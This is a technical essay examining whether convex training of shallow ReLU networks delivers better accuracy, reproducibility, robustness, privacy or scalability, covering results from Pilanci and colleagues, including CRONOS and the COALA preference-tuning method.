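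The two experiments together show how sensitive the convex results are to their settings. In the earlier comparison with Adam, the convex gated network scored 69.8% on ringnorm, and its middle three runs all lay between 69.5% and 69.9%. It scored 97.4% in the second experiment, which allowed weaker penalties, ran the solver to a tighter tolerance and could add a constant term to make each unit active on half the examples. Taking the best of five runs cannot explain a 28-point difference when the earlier runs were so close together. Some setting that the user still has to choose therefore changed accuracy by more than the choice between convex and gradient training did in the UCI comparison, except in the two cases where gradient training failed outright, which were Adam's ReLU networks on cardiotocography and SGD's gated networks on ecoli.

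### Two readings of the evidence

Zeger and Pilanci list improved generalisation as a practical advantage of convex training. They base this mainly on the two forecasting tasks, and attribute SGD's poorer ECG predictions to local minima. The ECG result supports their claim for that task, but the claim is too broad for the UCI data, where Mishkin and colleagues say only that convex networks generalise as well as those trained with Adam and SGD.

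The ICLR Blogposts article is more sceptical, concluding that finding the global optimum is "impossible in practice" and that approximations still lose precision. It considers convex solvers useful for small problems, where they are fast and need no step-size tuning, but doubts that they can compete with gradient descent on graphics cards in most deep-learning work. Its accuracy figures are the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results above, reprinted in a table whose caption does not mention that the networks are gated.

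Those results don't support the claim of lost precision well, since the sampled convex program came within 0.4 points of Adam on MNIST and beat it on CIFAR-10. The car and page-blocks data support the claim better. The sceptics are right that an image experiment cannot demonstrate the value of the global optimum if nobody can compute that optimum. The image results compare one approximate method with another.

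Pilanci co-authored every accuracy comparison described here, and the ICLR Blogposts article reprints results instead of repeating the experiments. An independent test could be small. On data with two or three inputs and a few hundred points, a solver can handle every pattern, so one could train networks of several widths at a range of β values and plot test error against the optimality gap.

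## Whether global optimality makes a network more reliable

Premise 3 also has a weaker form, which is that a global optimum might be more reliable even if it predicts no better on average. A network is reliable if repeating the training produces the same network, the trainer can tell when to stop, its predictions withstand small changes to the input, and it doesn't reveal individual training records. A global optimum helps with some of these properties much more than with others.

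### Reproducible training

The result of gradient training depends on the starting weights, the order of the batches and the step size. Mishkin and colleagues point to "model churn", in which networks trained by the same procedure give different predictions for the same inputs. Churn may not show up in average accuracy, since two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on up to 20% of them.

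The full convex program removes these sources of variation when its optimum is unique, but sampling activation patterns brings randomness back.

Mishkin and colleagues tested the effect on ten UCI data sets. They drew 10, 100 or 1,000 random vectors, repeated each draw ten times, and solved the resulting programs at 30 penalty strengths. They show the spread in test accuracy only as plots, and report that sampling caused significant variation on just one data set, heart-va. Its accuracies in another of their experiments are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a small test set of 40 patients, where each patient accounts for 2.5 points of accuracy.

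Their comparison with Adam and SGD on 20 data sets gives the second-lowest and second-highest accuracies over five restarts. With the convex ReLU solver and up to 2,500 patterns, these two accuracies differed on 14 data sets, by at most 3 points. They differed on only six with Adam and four with SGD. By this measure convex training was less repeatable in most cases, although it avoided Adam's failure on the cardiotocography data, where Adam's two accuracies were 22.8% and 36.5%. The Adam and SGD results are surprisingly uniform for networks with different starting weights, so the restarts may have varied less than intended.

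Using more patterns reduces the variation between runs. In Bai and colleagues' test with 40 points in a plane, the best and worst of 15 runs reached almost the same training loss once the program had 128 patterns. Such close agreement is not guaranteed for data with many features. Fixing the random seed makes either kind of training repeatable, but the result still depends on the arbitrary choice of seed.

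### Knowing when to stop

When the progress of SGD slows, the network may be near a global optimum, near a poor local minimum or on a flat stretch. A convex objective removes this ambiguity. If F is convex and g is its gradient at the current weights w, then

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ ‖g‖ ‖w − w*‖,

where w* is an optimum. A small gradient therefore implies a small optimality gap, provided that w* is not too far away.

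In Mishkin and colleagues' synthetic experiment, four SGD runs ended at suboptimal points even though all four had met the convergence test, a gradient norm below 0.001. Their gated solver, R-FISTA, uses the same threshold by default, but for that solver, meeting the threshold does limit the gap to the global optimum.

The limit is tighter when weight decay is stronger. In the gated program, the total length of the blocks is at most F(w)/β, both at w and at the optimum, so the distance between the two points is at most 2F(w)/β and the gap is at most 2‖g‖/β times the current objective. With ‖g‖ = 0.001, this is 20% of the objective for β = 0.01, but 200% for β = 0.001, which guarantees nothing. Weak weight decay therefore needs a stricter threshold on ‖g‖ or a dual bound.

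A guarantee about the objective also doesn't identify the best time to stop for accuracy. In Bai and colleagues' MNIST comparison, the solution with the lowest training loss had the worst accuracy:

| Method | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interior-point | 1.15 | 70.99% |
| ADMM, stopped early | 223 | 98.90% |
| SGD | 422 | 98.86% |

The program had 37,632 variables for 11,809 training images, and Bai and colleagues attribute the interior-point solution's poor accuracy to overfitting. The choice of loss also mattered, as the interior-point solver reached 98.21% accuracy with cross-entropy, a loss designed for classification.

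They stopped ADMM once its validation accuracy was satisfactory. This inflates that accuracy slightly, but not enough to explain a 28-point difference.

### Training against altered inputs

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input to cause a wrong prediction. If the attacker may change each feature by up to ρ, adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of every training point.

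Two standard attacks search for that version. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by ρ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, bringing the input back into the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. Neither is guaranteed to find the worst case, and the outer problem of choosing the weights remains non-convex.

Bai and colleagues replace both parts with a convex program. They start from the fact that a linear function x·v is easy to attack. The attacker lowers it most by moving each feature by ρ against the sign of its coefficient, which gives

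x·v − ρ‖v‖₁,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

The convex program describes a ReLU network correctly only while each unit keeps its activation pattern. Bai and colleagues therefore require the cone constraints to hold for every permitted change to the data. By the formula above, this means

(2D_i − I)Xvᵢ ≥ ρ‖vᵢ‖₁,

and the same for wᵢ. No unit can then switch on or off anywhere in the box of permitted inputs around a training point. The altered data may also allow patterns that the original data don't, so the program includes those as well.

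With the patterns fixed, the network is linear inside each box. Let z_k be the sum of vᵢ − wᵢ over all patterns that are on at training point k. For a label y_k of 1 or −1 and the hinge loss, the worst loss in the box is exactly

max(0, 1 − y_k x_k·z_k + ρ‖z_k‖₁).

The robust program minimises the average of these losses plus the usual group penalty, subject to the stricter cone constraints. It is convex, and the usual map turns its solution into a network. With ρ = 0 it becomes the original convex program.

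For ρ > 0, the robust program's optimal value is only an upper bound on that of adversarial training, because the program's stricter constraints exclude some networks. Suppose two training points lie at 0 and 1 on a line and ρ = 0.6. A unit that switches on or off between them would need its kink to be at least 0.6 from both, which is impossible. The program therefore excludes every network with a kink between the points, even if one of those networks has the lowest worst-case loss.

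Bai and colleagues tested a sampled version on 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, reduced to 7 × 7 pixels in three colours. The attacks used ρ = 10/255, about 4% of the range of a pixel. The networks had at most 36 patterns, and the accuracies are averages over seven runs:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, gradient | 79.6% | 47.1% | 45.6% |
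| Standard, convex | 81.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, gradient with FGSM | 75.3% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial, gradient with PGD | 76.6% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Adversarial, convex | 78.4% | 67.0% | 66.8% |

Standard convex training reached an objective about 45 times lower than standard gradient training did, and its network was slightly more accurate on clean images. On images altered by an attack, however, that network misclassified almost everything, while the gradient-trained network still got nearly half right. Bai and colleagues explain that standard training does not control the loss on altered inputs, and that optimising the training objective more accurately makes the problem worse.

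Convex training does better when the objective includes the attack. It beat gradient training with PGD by 4.4 points under attack and 1.8 points on clean images, in slightly less time (1,544 seconds against 1,764). It also reached a lower objective, 0.65 against 0.82, despite the extra constraints, so gradient training had not found the best network available. The 4.4-point gain is much larger than the variation between runs, but it comes from one small task with two classes.

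The solution's worst-case losses are exact only for the training images. For new images, the table shows how often two particular attacks failed, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

### Privacy and data deletion

Differential privacy limits how much a released model can depend on any one training record. Training is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two data sets that differ in one record and any set of outcomes, the probability of those outcomes on one data set is at most e^ε times that on the other, plus δ. Smaller ε and δ give more privacy.

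DP-SGD, the usual method for training with differential privacy, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. The standard analysis assumes that an attacker sees all the intermediate models, so the privacy loss accumulates over the steps. People often release only the final model, and convexity makes it possible to prove a tighter bound on the privacy loss in that case.

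We can see why by comparing two training runs on data sets that differ in one record. The runs separate when they reach the batch that contains that record. On later batches, both follow the same update rule. For a quadratic loss with curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the distance between the runs by |1 − ηh|. If h is between 0 and 2/η, the distance cannot grow, and each step adds noise that makes the runs harder to tell apart. If h is negative, as it can be for a non-convex loss, the distance grows.

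*Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) states the general version. If the curvature always lies between h₁ > 0 and h₂, and η is below 2/h₂, every step shrinks the distance by at least the factor max(|1 − ηh₁|, |1 − ηh₂|), which is less than 1, so the effect of an early record fades.

*Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy* (Romijnders and Koskela, 2024) applies a bound of this kind to two-layer networks. In one example, training makes 400 passes over 60,000 images in fixed batches of 1,000. The noise added to each batch's summed gradient has a standard deviation of 15 times the maximum gradient length. Adding up the privacy loss of all the passes gives ε of about 14 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With ηh₁ = 0.0001, the bound for the final model gives ε of about 1.2. DP-SGD achieves ε of 1.33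 without convexity by drawing its batches at random, but random batches vary in size and are harder to process efficiently.

The bound does not apply to the exact convex program, because the program's cone constraints depend on the private data and its group penalty doesn't give the objective positive curvature in every direction. Romijnders and Koskela therefore drop the constraints and penalise squared lengths. The result is a gated network with random gates, which don't depend on the training data and so reveal nothing about them. Because the gating and the penalty are different, the network's global optimum is not that of the ReLU training objective.

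They compared this model with a ReLU network trained by DP-SGD. The fixed-batch method below is noisy gradient descent that passes through the same batches in order. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs, in per cent, with step sizes small enough for the theorem to apply:

| Model and training | MNIST, ε = 1.33 | MNIST, ε = 4.76 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1.33 | CIFAR-10, ε = 4.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
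| ReLU, DP-SGD | 91.2 | 93.4 | 41.7 | 46.4 |
| Convex, DP-SGD | 92.5 | 94.5 | 41.5 | 45.3 |
| Convex, fixed batches | 91.0 | 93.2 | 41.7 | 45.0 |

The convex model with fixed batches roughly matches the ReLU network, except on CIFAR-10 at the weaker privacy level, where it is 1.4 points worse. These results are safer evidence than those of the main experiments, in which Romijnders and Koskela assumed the step-size condition without enforcing it. The privacy comes from the noise and the curvature of the objective. It doesn't require training to reach the optimum, which the noise prevents.

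Without convexity, hiding the intermediate models may bring no benefit. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructs a non-convex loss under which every step encodes the evidence from all earlier steps in the current weights, so the final model leaks as much as the whole sequence. This is a worst case, and attacks on ordinary networks usually extract less than the standard bound allows. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) finds that for non-convex losses, hiding the intermediate models may help when batches are small relative to the noise. But a record's privacy loss then levels off above zero, whereas for convex losses it keeps falling as training continues.

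Being close to the optimum matters more for deleting data. Suppose the objective is an average over n records, each record's loss has a gradient of length at most L, and the curvature is at least h₁. Replacing one record then moves the optimum by at most 2L/(h₁n). With L = 1, h₁ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, this bound is 0.004, so a little noise can hide whether the record was in the training data. But a network with an optimality gap of one millionth can be 0.014 from the optimum, which is more than three times that bound.

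The same issue arises in objective perturbation, which adds noise to the objective once and releases the minimiser. The original privacy guarantee assumes exact minimisation, but *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) gives a guarantee for the weights after a fixed number of ordinary gradient steps. This guarantee requires a smooth, strongly convex loss that depends on the weights only through a linear function. The exact convex program also fails this requirement, because its group penalty is not smooth.

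*SoK* (2026), a survey of data deletion, concludes that certified methods for convex losses scale poorly to deep networks, whose losses violate the methods' assumptions. Deletion guarantees do exist for non-convex networks in narrow settings. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a gradient step that raises the loss on a record can approximately remove that record's influence, provided the starting network approximately satisfies the KKT conditions. Every well-behaved constrained optimum satisfies these conditions, but so do some suboptimal points. The experiment on two-layer networks used only ten training points, each with 1,000 features.

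### What an optimality certificate covers

An optimality certificate, such as a dual bound equal to the training objective, holds even if the data are wrong. Take the two-point example from the derivation, with targets 1 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 1, and suppose that someone records the second target as −2. The optimal network is now

−1.9 max(0, x) + 0.9 max(0, −x).

The network trained on the mislabelled data predicts −1.9 at x = 1, where the truth is 2. Its objective is 0.29, the same as with the correct target. The dual variable (0.1, −0.1) gives a lower bound of 0.29, which certifies that the network is globally optimal even though its prediction is off by 3.9. The network trained on the correct targets predicts better, but its objective on the mislabelled data is 7.89, so a check for optimality on that data would reject it.

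Shifted data cause a similar problem. With the correct targets, the optimal network predicts 1.9x for positive x. If the true function levels off at 2 beyond x = 1, the prediction at x = 3 is 5.7, which is 3.7 too high. No training point lies there, so the error affects neither the objective nor the bound.

A certificate does help with diagnosis. If a certified network predicts badly, the cause must be the data, the penalty, the loss or the type of network, not the optimiser. This excludes one source of failure in applications such as vehicle control, which Zeger and Pilanci mention. A certificate for a sampled program excludes less, because the missing patterns may also be the cause.

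Verification, unlike a certificate of global optimality, checks whether a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in some region. It uses only the network's weights, so the result doesn't depend on how the network was trained. Suppose the output must lie between 1.5 and 2.5 whenever x is between 0.9 and 1.1. The suboptimal network 1.9 max(0, x), whose objective on the correct data is 0.695, passes because its outputs there run from 1.71 to 2.09. The certified optimum for the mislabelled data fails, with outputs from −2.09 to −1.71. The suboptimal network would fail a similar requirement near x = −1, where it outputs 0. Someone has to know the correct outputs to set either requirement.

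For a two-layer network with more inputs, a change of up to ρ in each feature moves a unit's input by at most ρ‖u‖₁. If |x·u| exceeds this amount for every unit, no unit switches, the network is linear in the region, and the formula that Bai and colleagues use gives its exact range. If s units can switch, an exact check may have to consider up to 2^s combinations. Convex relaxations bound the worst-case loss faster, but the bounds may be loose. Bai and colleagues cite relaxations based on linear and semidefinite programming, which apply to networks trained entirely by non-convex methods.

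## Deeper networks and the models in everyday use

Premise 4 is that results for two-layer networks also hold for the networks in use. Those networks have many layers and learn from far more data, and their training usually stops before it converges. Depth alone is enough to invalidate the equality behind the convex program.

### A duality gap at three layers

For two-layer networks, the best dual bound equals the lowest possible training objective. Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021) asked whether this also holds for deeper networks in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*. They began with linear networks, which have no ReLU, so the outputs on the training data are XW₁W₂⋯W_L. They looked for the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the targets exactly.

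Let M be the product of the L weight matrices, and let σᵢ be its singular values, which measure how much M stretches inputs along its main directions. The cheapest way to build M from L layers has a penalty of

(L/2) Σᵢ σᵢ^{2/L}.

With two layers, this is the nuclear norm of M (the sum of its singular values), which is convex. With three or more layers, the exponent is below 1 and the function is not convex.

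Suppose a three-layer linear network has to reproduce its input on the training points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then M is the identity matrix, both singular values are 1, and the lowest penalty is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The best dual bound is only 2.38.

The gap arises because the two directions share a first layer. If the size of W₁ (the square root of its summed squared entries) is fixed at t, each direction gets a strength of t/√2, because W₁ has to transmit both. The later layers compensate, which adds a penalty of √2/t per direction, or 2.83/t in total. The dual value is 2/t, which is the penalty for a different network with two branches that each have a first layer of size t. Adding ½t² for one first layer and minimizing over t gives 3 for the standard network and 2.38 for the dual.

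Wang and colleagues state that the gap vanishes exactly when all the singular values are equal. The example contradicts this, because both of its singular values are 1 and the gap is not zero. Their formulas imply that the gap vanishes only if M has at most one non-zero singular value, which is always the case for a network with a single output. For standard three-layer ReLU networks, they prove that there is no gap when the data have rank one and the network has one output. They leave the general case open.

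A duality gap means only that this route to an equivalent convex program fails, and the problem can still be easy to solve. Standard deep linear networks have a gap, for example, yet Wang and colleagues give their global optimum in closed form.

### Closing the gap with parallel networks

The two-branch network in the example is a parallel network, a sum of separate sub-networks that share only the input. Wang and colleagues prove that parallel networks of any depth, linear or ReLU, have no duality gap if the penalty is changed and the network has enough branches (at most nc + 1 are needed for n training points and c outputs).

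Ordinary weight decay fails because its penalty is lower when the output is concentrated in few branches. Halving the output of a three-layer branch reduces its penalty only to 63%, so splitting the branch into two that each produce half the output raises the total penalty by 26%. In a two-layer network, splitting a unit leaves the penalty unchanged, and the convex program depends on this. Wang and colleagues restore the property by penalising the L-th power of each layer's size instead of its square, which makes a branch's penalty proportional to its output. With two layers, each hidden unit is a branch and the L-th power is the square, so the two conditions reduce to a large enough width and ordinary weight decay.

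The theorem does not provide a practical solver. The dual constraint now requires a search over all the weights of a deep branch instead of the weights of a single unit. Wang and colleagues concede that this search can be difficult and that the practical benefit for training deep networks remains uncertain.

Haeffele and Vidal's earlier theory gives a condition for global optimality in deep parallel networks without listing activation patterns. As Zeger and Pilanci describe it, a local minimum is global if at least one sub-network has only zero weights. If adding a sub-network could lower the objective, the zero sub-network could lower it by moving its weights in that direction, so the point would not be a local minimum. But one still has to establish that the network is at a local minimum, and finding a path of descent can itself be NP-hard.

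### The three-layer program

Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Path Regularization*, derive an explicit convex program for three-layer parallel ReLU networks. In sub-network k, let u_{kj} be the weights of first-layer unit j, a_{kjl} the connection from that unit to second-layer unit l, and b_{kl} the output weight of unit l. The path penalty is

β Σ_k √( Σ_{j,l} ‖u_{kj}‖² a_{kjl}² b_{kl}² ).

A sub-network's penalty is the square root of a sum over its paths, where each path contributes the squared product of its weights. Doubling the sub-network's output doubles its penalty, as the convex program requires.

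Take sub-networks with m₁ first-layer units and one second-layer unit. Fix an activation pattern D_j and a connection sign s_j for each first-layer unit, and a pattern E for the second-layer unit. If the output weight is positive, the sub-network's output on the training data is

E Σⱼ s_j D_j X v_j,

where v_j is u_j multiplied by the sizes of the two later weights on its path. This is linear in the vectors v_j. Let c run over all combinations of patterns and signs, and let w_{cj} play the role of v_{cj} for negative output weights. The program is to minimise

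½ ‖Σ_c E_c Σⱼ s_{cj} D_{cj} X(v_{cj} − w_{cj}) − y‖² + β Σ_c ( √(Σⱼ ‖v_{cj}‖²) + √(Σⱼ ‖w_{cj}‖²) )

subject to (2D_{cj} − I)Xv_{cj} ≥ 0 and (2E_c − I) Σⱼ s_{cj} D_{cj} X v_{cj} ≥ 0, and the same for w. It is again a group lasso with cone constraints, but each block now represents a whole sub-network instead of one unit.

Ergen and Pilanci allow several second-layer units per sub-network and present this as an advance on *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021), which allowed only one. However, their formula for recovering the weights makes all the second-layer units in a sub-network identical, so using m₂ of them has the same effect as using one and dividing β by √m₂. In the resulting network, no two distinct second-layer units take input from the same first-layer units, whereas in a standard deep network they all do, which lets many later units reuse one feature.

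The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of patterns in a two-layer network. For 100 points in a plane with a constant term, a single unit has 9,902 patterns. A sub-network with two first-layer units requires a choice of two patterns and two signs. The second-layer unit then receives data of rank up to 6, which allow up to 150 million patterns. This makes about 3 × 10¹⁶ combinations, or about 5 × 10²³ with three first-layer units. Ergen and Pilanci give a solving time of order n^{3(m₁+1)r}, leaving out factors that don't depend on n. With r = 3 and two first-layer units, that is n²⁷.

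To avoid an exponent that grows with the data's rank, they replace the data matrix with an approximation of lower rank r. The objective is then at most

(1 + √(m₁m₂) Rσ/β)²

times the optimum, where σ is the largest singular value left out and R bounds how fast the loss can change. In their synthetic test, with m₁ = m₂ = R = σ = 1 and β = 0.1, this is a factor of 121, although the measured objective was closer to the optimum than that. In their CIFAR-10 experiment m₁ was 100 and β was 0.001. With R = 1, leaving out a direction with singular value 1 would then allow a factor of 100 million.

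Ergen and Pilanci solved the exact program for five points with two features and found an optimum of 0.0007. Five SGD runs ended between 0.0027 and 0.0239 with 5 sub-networks, and between 0.0008 and 0.0009 with 40. Extra sub-networks helped gradient training here, as extra units do in two-layer networks.

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, they report higher final test accuracy for the convex model than for the parallel network trained directly. They trained the convex model itself with SGD on CIFAR-10 and Adam on Fashion-MNIST, and the exact program would have been far too large for either dataset. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* also used an approximate form of its program for images. As in the two-layer image experiments, nobody computed the global optimum.

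### Convolution and attention

Convex versions also exist for single convolutional and attention layers. One example is a convolutional network with one layer of filters, a ReLU and average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the image. Two filters can merge, just as two ordinary units can, if they are on at the same patches of all the training images and their output weights have the same sign. The convex program therefore has the usual form, with patterns over patches instead of images. A second convolutional layer would bring back the difficulties of depth.

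An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, lets each token of a text gather information from the others. Zeger and Pilanci write that convex versions of it rely on the nuclear norm. The simplest case shows why. Let the rows of X be the tokens of one text, and leave out the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into proportions. Head h of the layer then outputs

XA_hXᵀXB_h,

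where A_h determines how much each token draws on the others and B_h what it takes from them. This is linear in the products of an entry of A_h and an entry of B_h. Collect these products, summed over the heads, in a matrix Z. Weight decay on A_h and B_h then becomes a nuclear-norm penalty on Z, and the problem is convex if the layer has enough heads.

The drawback is the size of Z. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, represents each token by 4,096 numbers. For one layer of that width, Z would have 16.8 million rows and as many columns, or 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Real attention layers also use the softmax, split A_h into separate query and key matrices, and are stacked dozens deep.

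Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Convex Neural Networks with Burer-Monteiro Factorization*, acknowledge that such penalties become too computationally demanding to use even at moderate scale. They propose storing the large matrix as a product of two thin ones. This saves memory, but because both factors are unknown, their product reintroduces the non-convexity that the convex formulation had removed.

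### CRONOS

Two recent systems apply convex training to parts of larger models and train the rest with gradient methods. Feng, Frangella and Pilanci (2024) present *CRONOS*, a solver for the two-layer program that they describe as the first to scale to data like ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. They note that earlier work was limited to reduced versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

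CRONOS is a form of ADMM, the method that Bai and colleagues used. Their version stores and factorises a matrix with one row for every unknown. CRONOS solves the same linear systems approximately by the conjugate gradient method, which needs only matrix-vector products and suits graphics cards. After K iterations, the objective value at the average of the iterates is within order 1/K of the optimum, and the constraint violation is also of order 1/K, provided that the errors in solving the linear systems have a finite sum.

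The proof in *CRONOS* concerns the convex reformulation. To train networks with more layers, Feng and colleagues combine the solver with alternating minimisation in a method called CRONOS-AM, which optimises one group of layers while holding the others fixed, then switches. Even if every convex step is exact, such a procedure can end at weights that can be improved only by changing more than one group at once. For example, at the origin, the function (ab − 1)² from the introduction stays at 1 if only a or only b changes, but changing both can lower it. The solver's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to a deep network that CRONOS-AM trains.

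### COALA

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, a 2026 paper by Miria Feng and Mert Pilanci, applies CRONOS to language models. Preference tuning adapts a model using examples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The usual direct method, DPO, changes the model's weights to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference.

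Feng and Pilanci's method, COALA, trains a two-layer ReLU network to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, without changing the language model's weights. The network's input is the language model's last hidden layer, which has 4,096 features for Llama-3.1-8B. During text generation, the language model produces candidate tokens, and at regular intervals the small network's scores shift their probabilities.

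| Part of the system | Training | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, up to 8 billion weights | Earlier gradient training, then frozen | Nothing |
| Both layers of the small network | CRONOS, squared loss, sampled patterns | The optimum of the sampled program |
| Output layer of the small network, second stage | AdamW, logistic loss, first layer frozen | The problem is convex, but the proved rate is for another optimiser |
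| Generated text | None; the small network adjusts probabilities | Nothing |

For the second stage, Feng and Pilanci prove a convergence rate for accelerated gradient descent, but their algorithm uses AdamW. This stage's objective also has no weight-decay term, so if the features perfectly separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, the logistic loss has no minimum, because larger weights always lower it. The final network is not a joint optimum of either stage, since its first layer comes from one objective and its output layer from another.

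Feng and Pilanci rely on Kim and Pilanci's theorem to go from sampled patterns to the full problem, and they call the difference negligible. That theorem assumes random normal data, and its guarantee is loose.

The baselines were DPO, a related method called ORPO, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers without comparisons. An AI judge compared each method's answers with GPT-4's. The table gives the percentage that the judge preferred, adjusted for length and averaged over three runs:

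| Model and tuning data | SFT | ORPO | DPO | COALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, tutoring | 6.8 | 17.0 | 24.2 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 8.4 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Mistral-7B, general | 6.2 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 20.8 |
| Dolphin-7B, tutoring | 17.4 | 25.1 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Dolphin-7B, film reviews | 16.2 | 24.9 | 33.9 | 39.7 |
| Dolphin-7B, general | 14.9 | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tutoring | 10.9 | 23.9 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
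| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 8.2 | 12.1 | 21.8 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 7.4 | 12.9 | 18.9 | 20.6 |

COALA led throughout, beating DPO by 0.2 to 6.1 points. Its results were less favourable on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, where it scored higher than plain SFT on five of the same nine combinations, lower on three and equal on one. With Mistral-7B and the tutoring data, it scored 6.9 out of 10, against 8.1 for SFT.

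Feng and Pilanci also asked 107 people to choose among the four methods' answers. Participants chose COALA's answers 39.1% of the time on tutoring questions and DPO's 28.8% of the time. On film reviews, the figures were 42.7% for COALA and 24.8% for DPO. If each participant counts as one observation, as in the paper's error bars, COALA's lead on tutoring questions is only about 1.3 standard errors.

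COALA tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the tutoring data with 17.6% of the operations that DPO needed, and it ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Most of this saving probably comes from freezing the language model, so any method that trains a small network on fixed features would share it. No baseline trains a small network with gradient methods and generates text in the same way as COALA, so we can't tell from the win rates how much of the effect is due to convex training and how much to the overall design.

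One test does compare optimisers on the same frozen features. Across five language models and three data sets, the first-stage classifier was more accurate with CRONOS than with AdamW in 14 of 15 cases, by 4.0 percentage points on average. The largest difference was 10.3 points, for Dolphin-7B on film reviews. This is the most direct evidence that convex training can help inside a large model. But Feng and Pilanci describe the AdamW runs only as "vanilla", and they report accuracies but not training objective values, so AdamW may have needed more tuning or steps. The features also limit the accuracy any optimiser can reach. On the general data set, the best classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 57.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

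Feng and Pilanci expect COALA to fall further behind full fine-tuning when the frozen features don't distinguish the preferred answers, or when the task requires deep changes in how the model writes.

### How large models are trained

The two-layer theorem describes the minimum of a fixed objective, the loss on n given points plus weight decay. Developers of large language models typically set a computing budget in advance and stop training when it runs out. During pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, they use much of the data only once. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 per weight.

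In a single pass, the loss on each new batch, measured before the model learns from it, is an unbiased estimate of the error on new text from the same sources. A lower loss then means better predictions, so premise 3 holds more directly than in the small-data experiments. The global optimum of the training loss is still not a useful target, because a sufficiently large network would reach it by memorising its training text. The developer cares about how far the expected loss falls for each unit of computation, and an optimiser can improve that without coming near any global optimum.

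Weight decay also plays a different role. Feng and Pilanci's fine-tuning baselines, for example, use AdamW with a peak step size of 0.0002, a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01 and batches of 16. With these settings, weight decay shrinks the weights by at most 0.0002% per step. One pass over the 59,045 tutoring pairs takes about 3,690 steps, so weight decay shrinks them by less than 1% in total. Shrinking the weights by a factor of 2.7 would take 500,000 steps, even at the peak step size.

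In the convex program, weight decay balances the layers and sets most blocks to zero. It can't do either in so little time. AdamW also rescales each weight's gradient separately but not its decay, so even if it converged, it would generally not stop at a stationary point of the loss plus ordinary weight decay.

The width condition is another obstacle, because the general guarantee for two-layer networks needs about as many hidden units as the number of training points times the number of outputs. A language model has fewer weights than training tokens, so it has too few hidden units to meet this condition. Its critical width might be far below what the guarantee requires, but nobody can compute it, and the hardness results for narrow networks apply if the model's width is below the critical width.

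### Equal loss, different models

An optimiser could also matter without changing the training loss, because the loss is an average and models with the same average can differ on individual examples. Suppose one language model has a loss of 2.0 on each of 1,000 tokens, while another has 1.9 on 900 of them and 2.9 on the other 100. Both average 2.0, but if those 100 tokens are the steps of calculations, the second model is much worse at arithmetic.

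All global optima of the two-layer convex program make the same predictions on the training data. But two networks that stop training at the same loss above the minimum can make different predictions even on that data, and a dual bound gives no way to distinguish between them.

Experiments with spiking networks, whose units communicate through binary pulses, show how models that fit the training data can differ on new data. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) extends the zero-gap result to parallel spiking networks and reduces their training to a lasso over binary patterns. For typical data, two sufficiently wide hidden layers can produce all 2ⁿ patterns of n training points, so the experiments sampled patterns from several sources. The convex solver fitted the training data in most settings, but test accuracy depended on the source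 of the patterns.

The best convex variant beat the standard gradient method on an addition task and on a task that compares the first and last inputs of a sequence. It matched that method on handwritten digits presented as sequences. On addition in bases 3 and 5, it did worse than a network with fixed recurrent weights. So even with exact optimisation, test accuracy depended mainly on the choice of features, as in the two-layer image experiments.

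In Liu and colleagues' experiment with ResNet18, a standard deep network, adding momentum to SGD changed test accuracy by 33 points, even though the network fit the training data perfectly with or without it. The networks had an artificially bad starting point, so ordinary runs may differ much less. COALA compares CRONOS with AdamW on features from language models, but it doesn't match the two optimisers by training loss, so it can't settle whether their test accuracy would differ at the same loss.

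### Where the convex approach fits

The best reply to these objections is to apply convex training only where its assumptions hold. A small network on top of frozen features is a true two-layer network. Its training set is fixed, training to convergence is practical, and the user can choose the penalty. The theorem applies without any extension to deeper networks, although with thousands of features the solver still has to sample the patterns. COALA's classifier results suggest that the gain can be worthwhile.

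Small signal-processing problems, such as the heart-signal forecasts, meet the same conditions with far fewer inputs, so a practitioner can cover more of the patterns. A convex solver also avoids the search over step sizes.

One could also build a deep network from shallow ones by training each on the frozen outputs of the one before. Ergen and Pilanci cite work by Belilovsky and colleagues in which layer-by-layer training of three-layer blocks came close to the performance of VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. Convex solvers could in principle train such blocks, but optimizing each block in turn is not the same as optimizing the whole network jointly.

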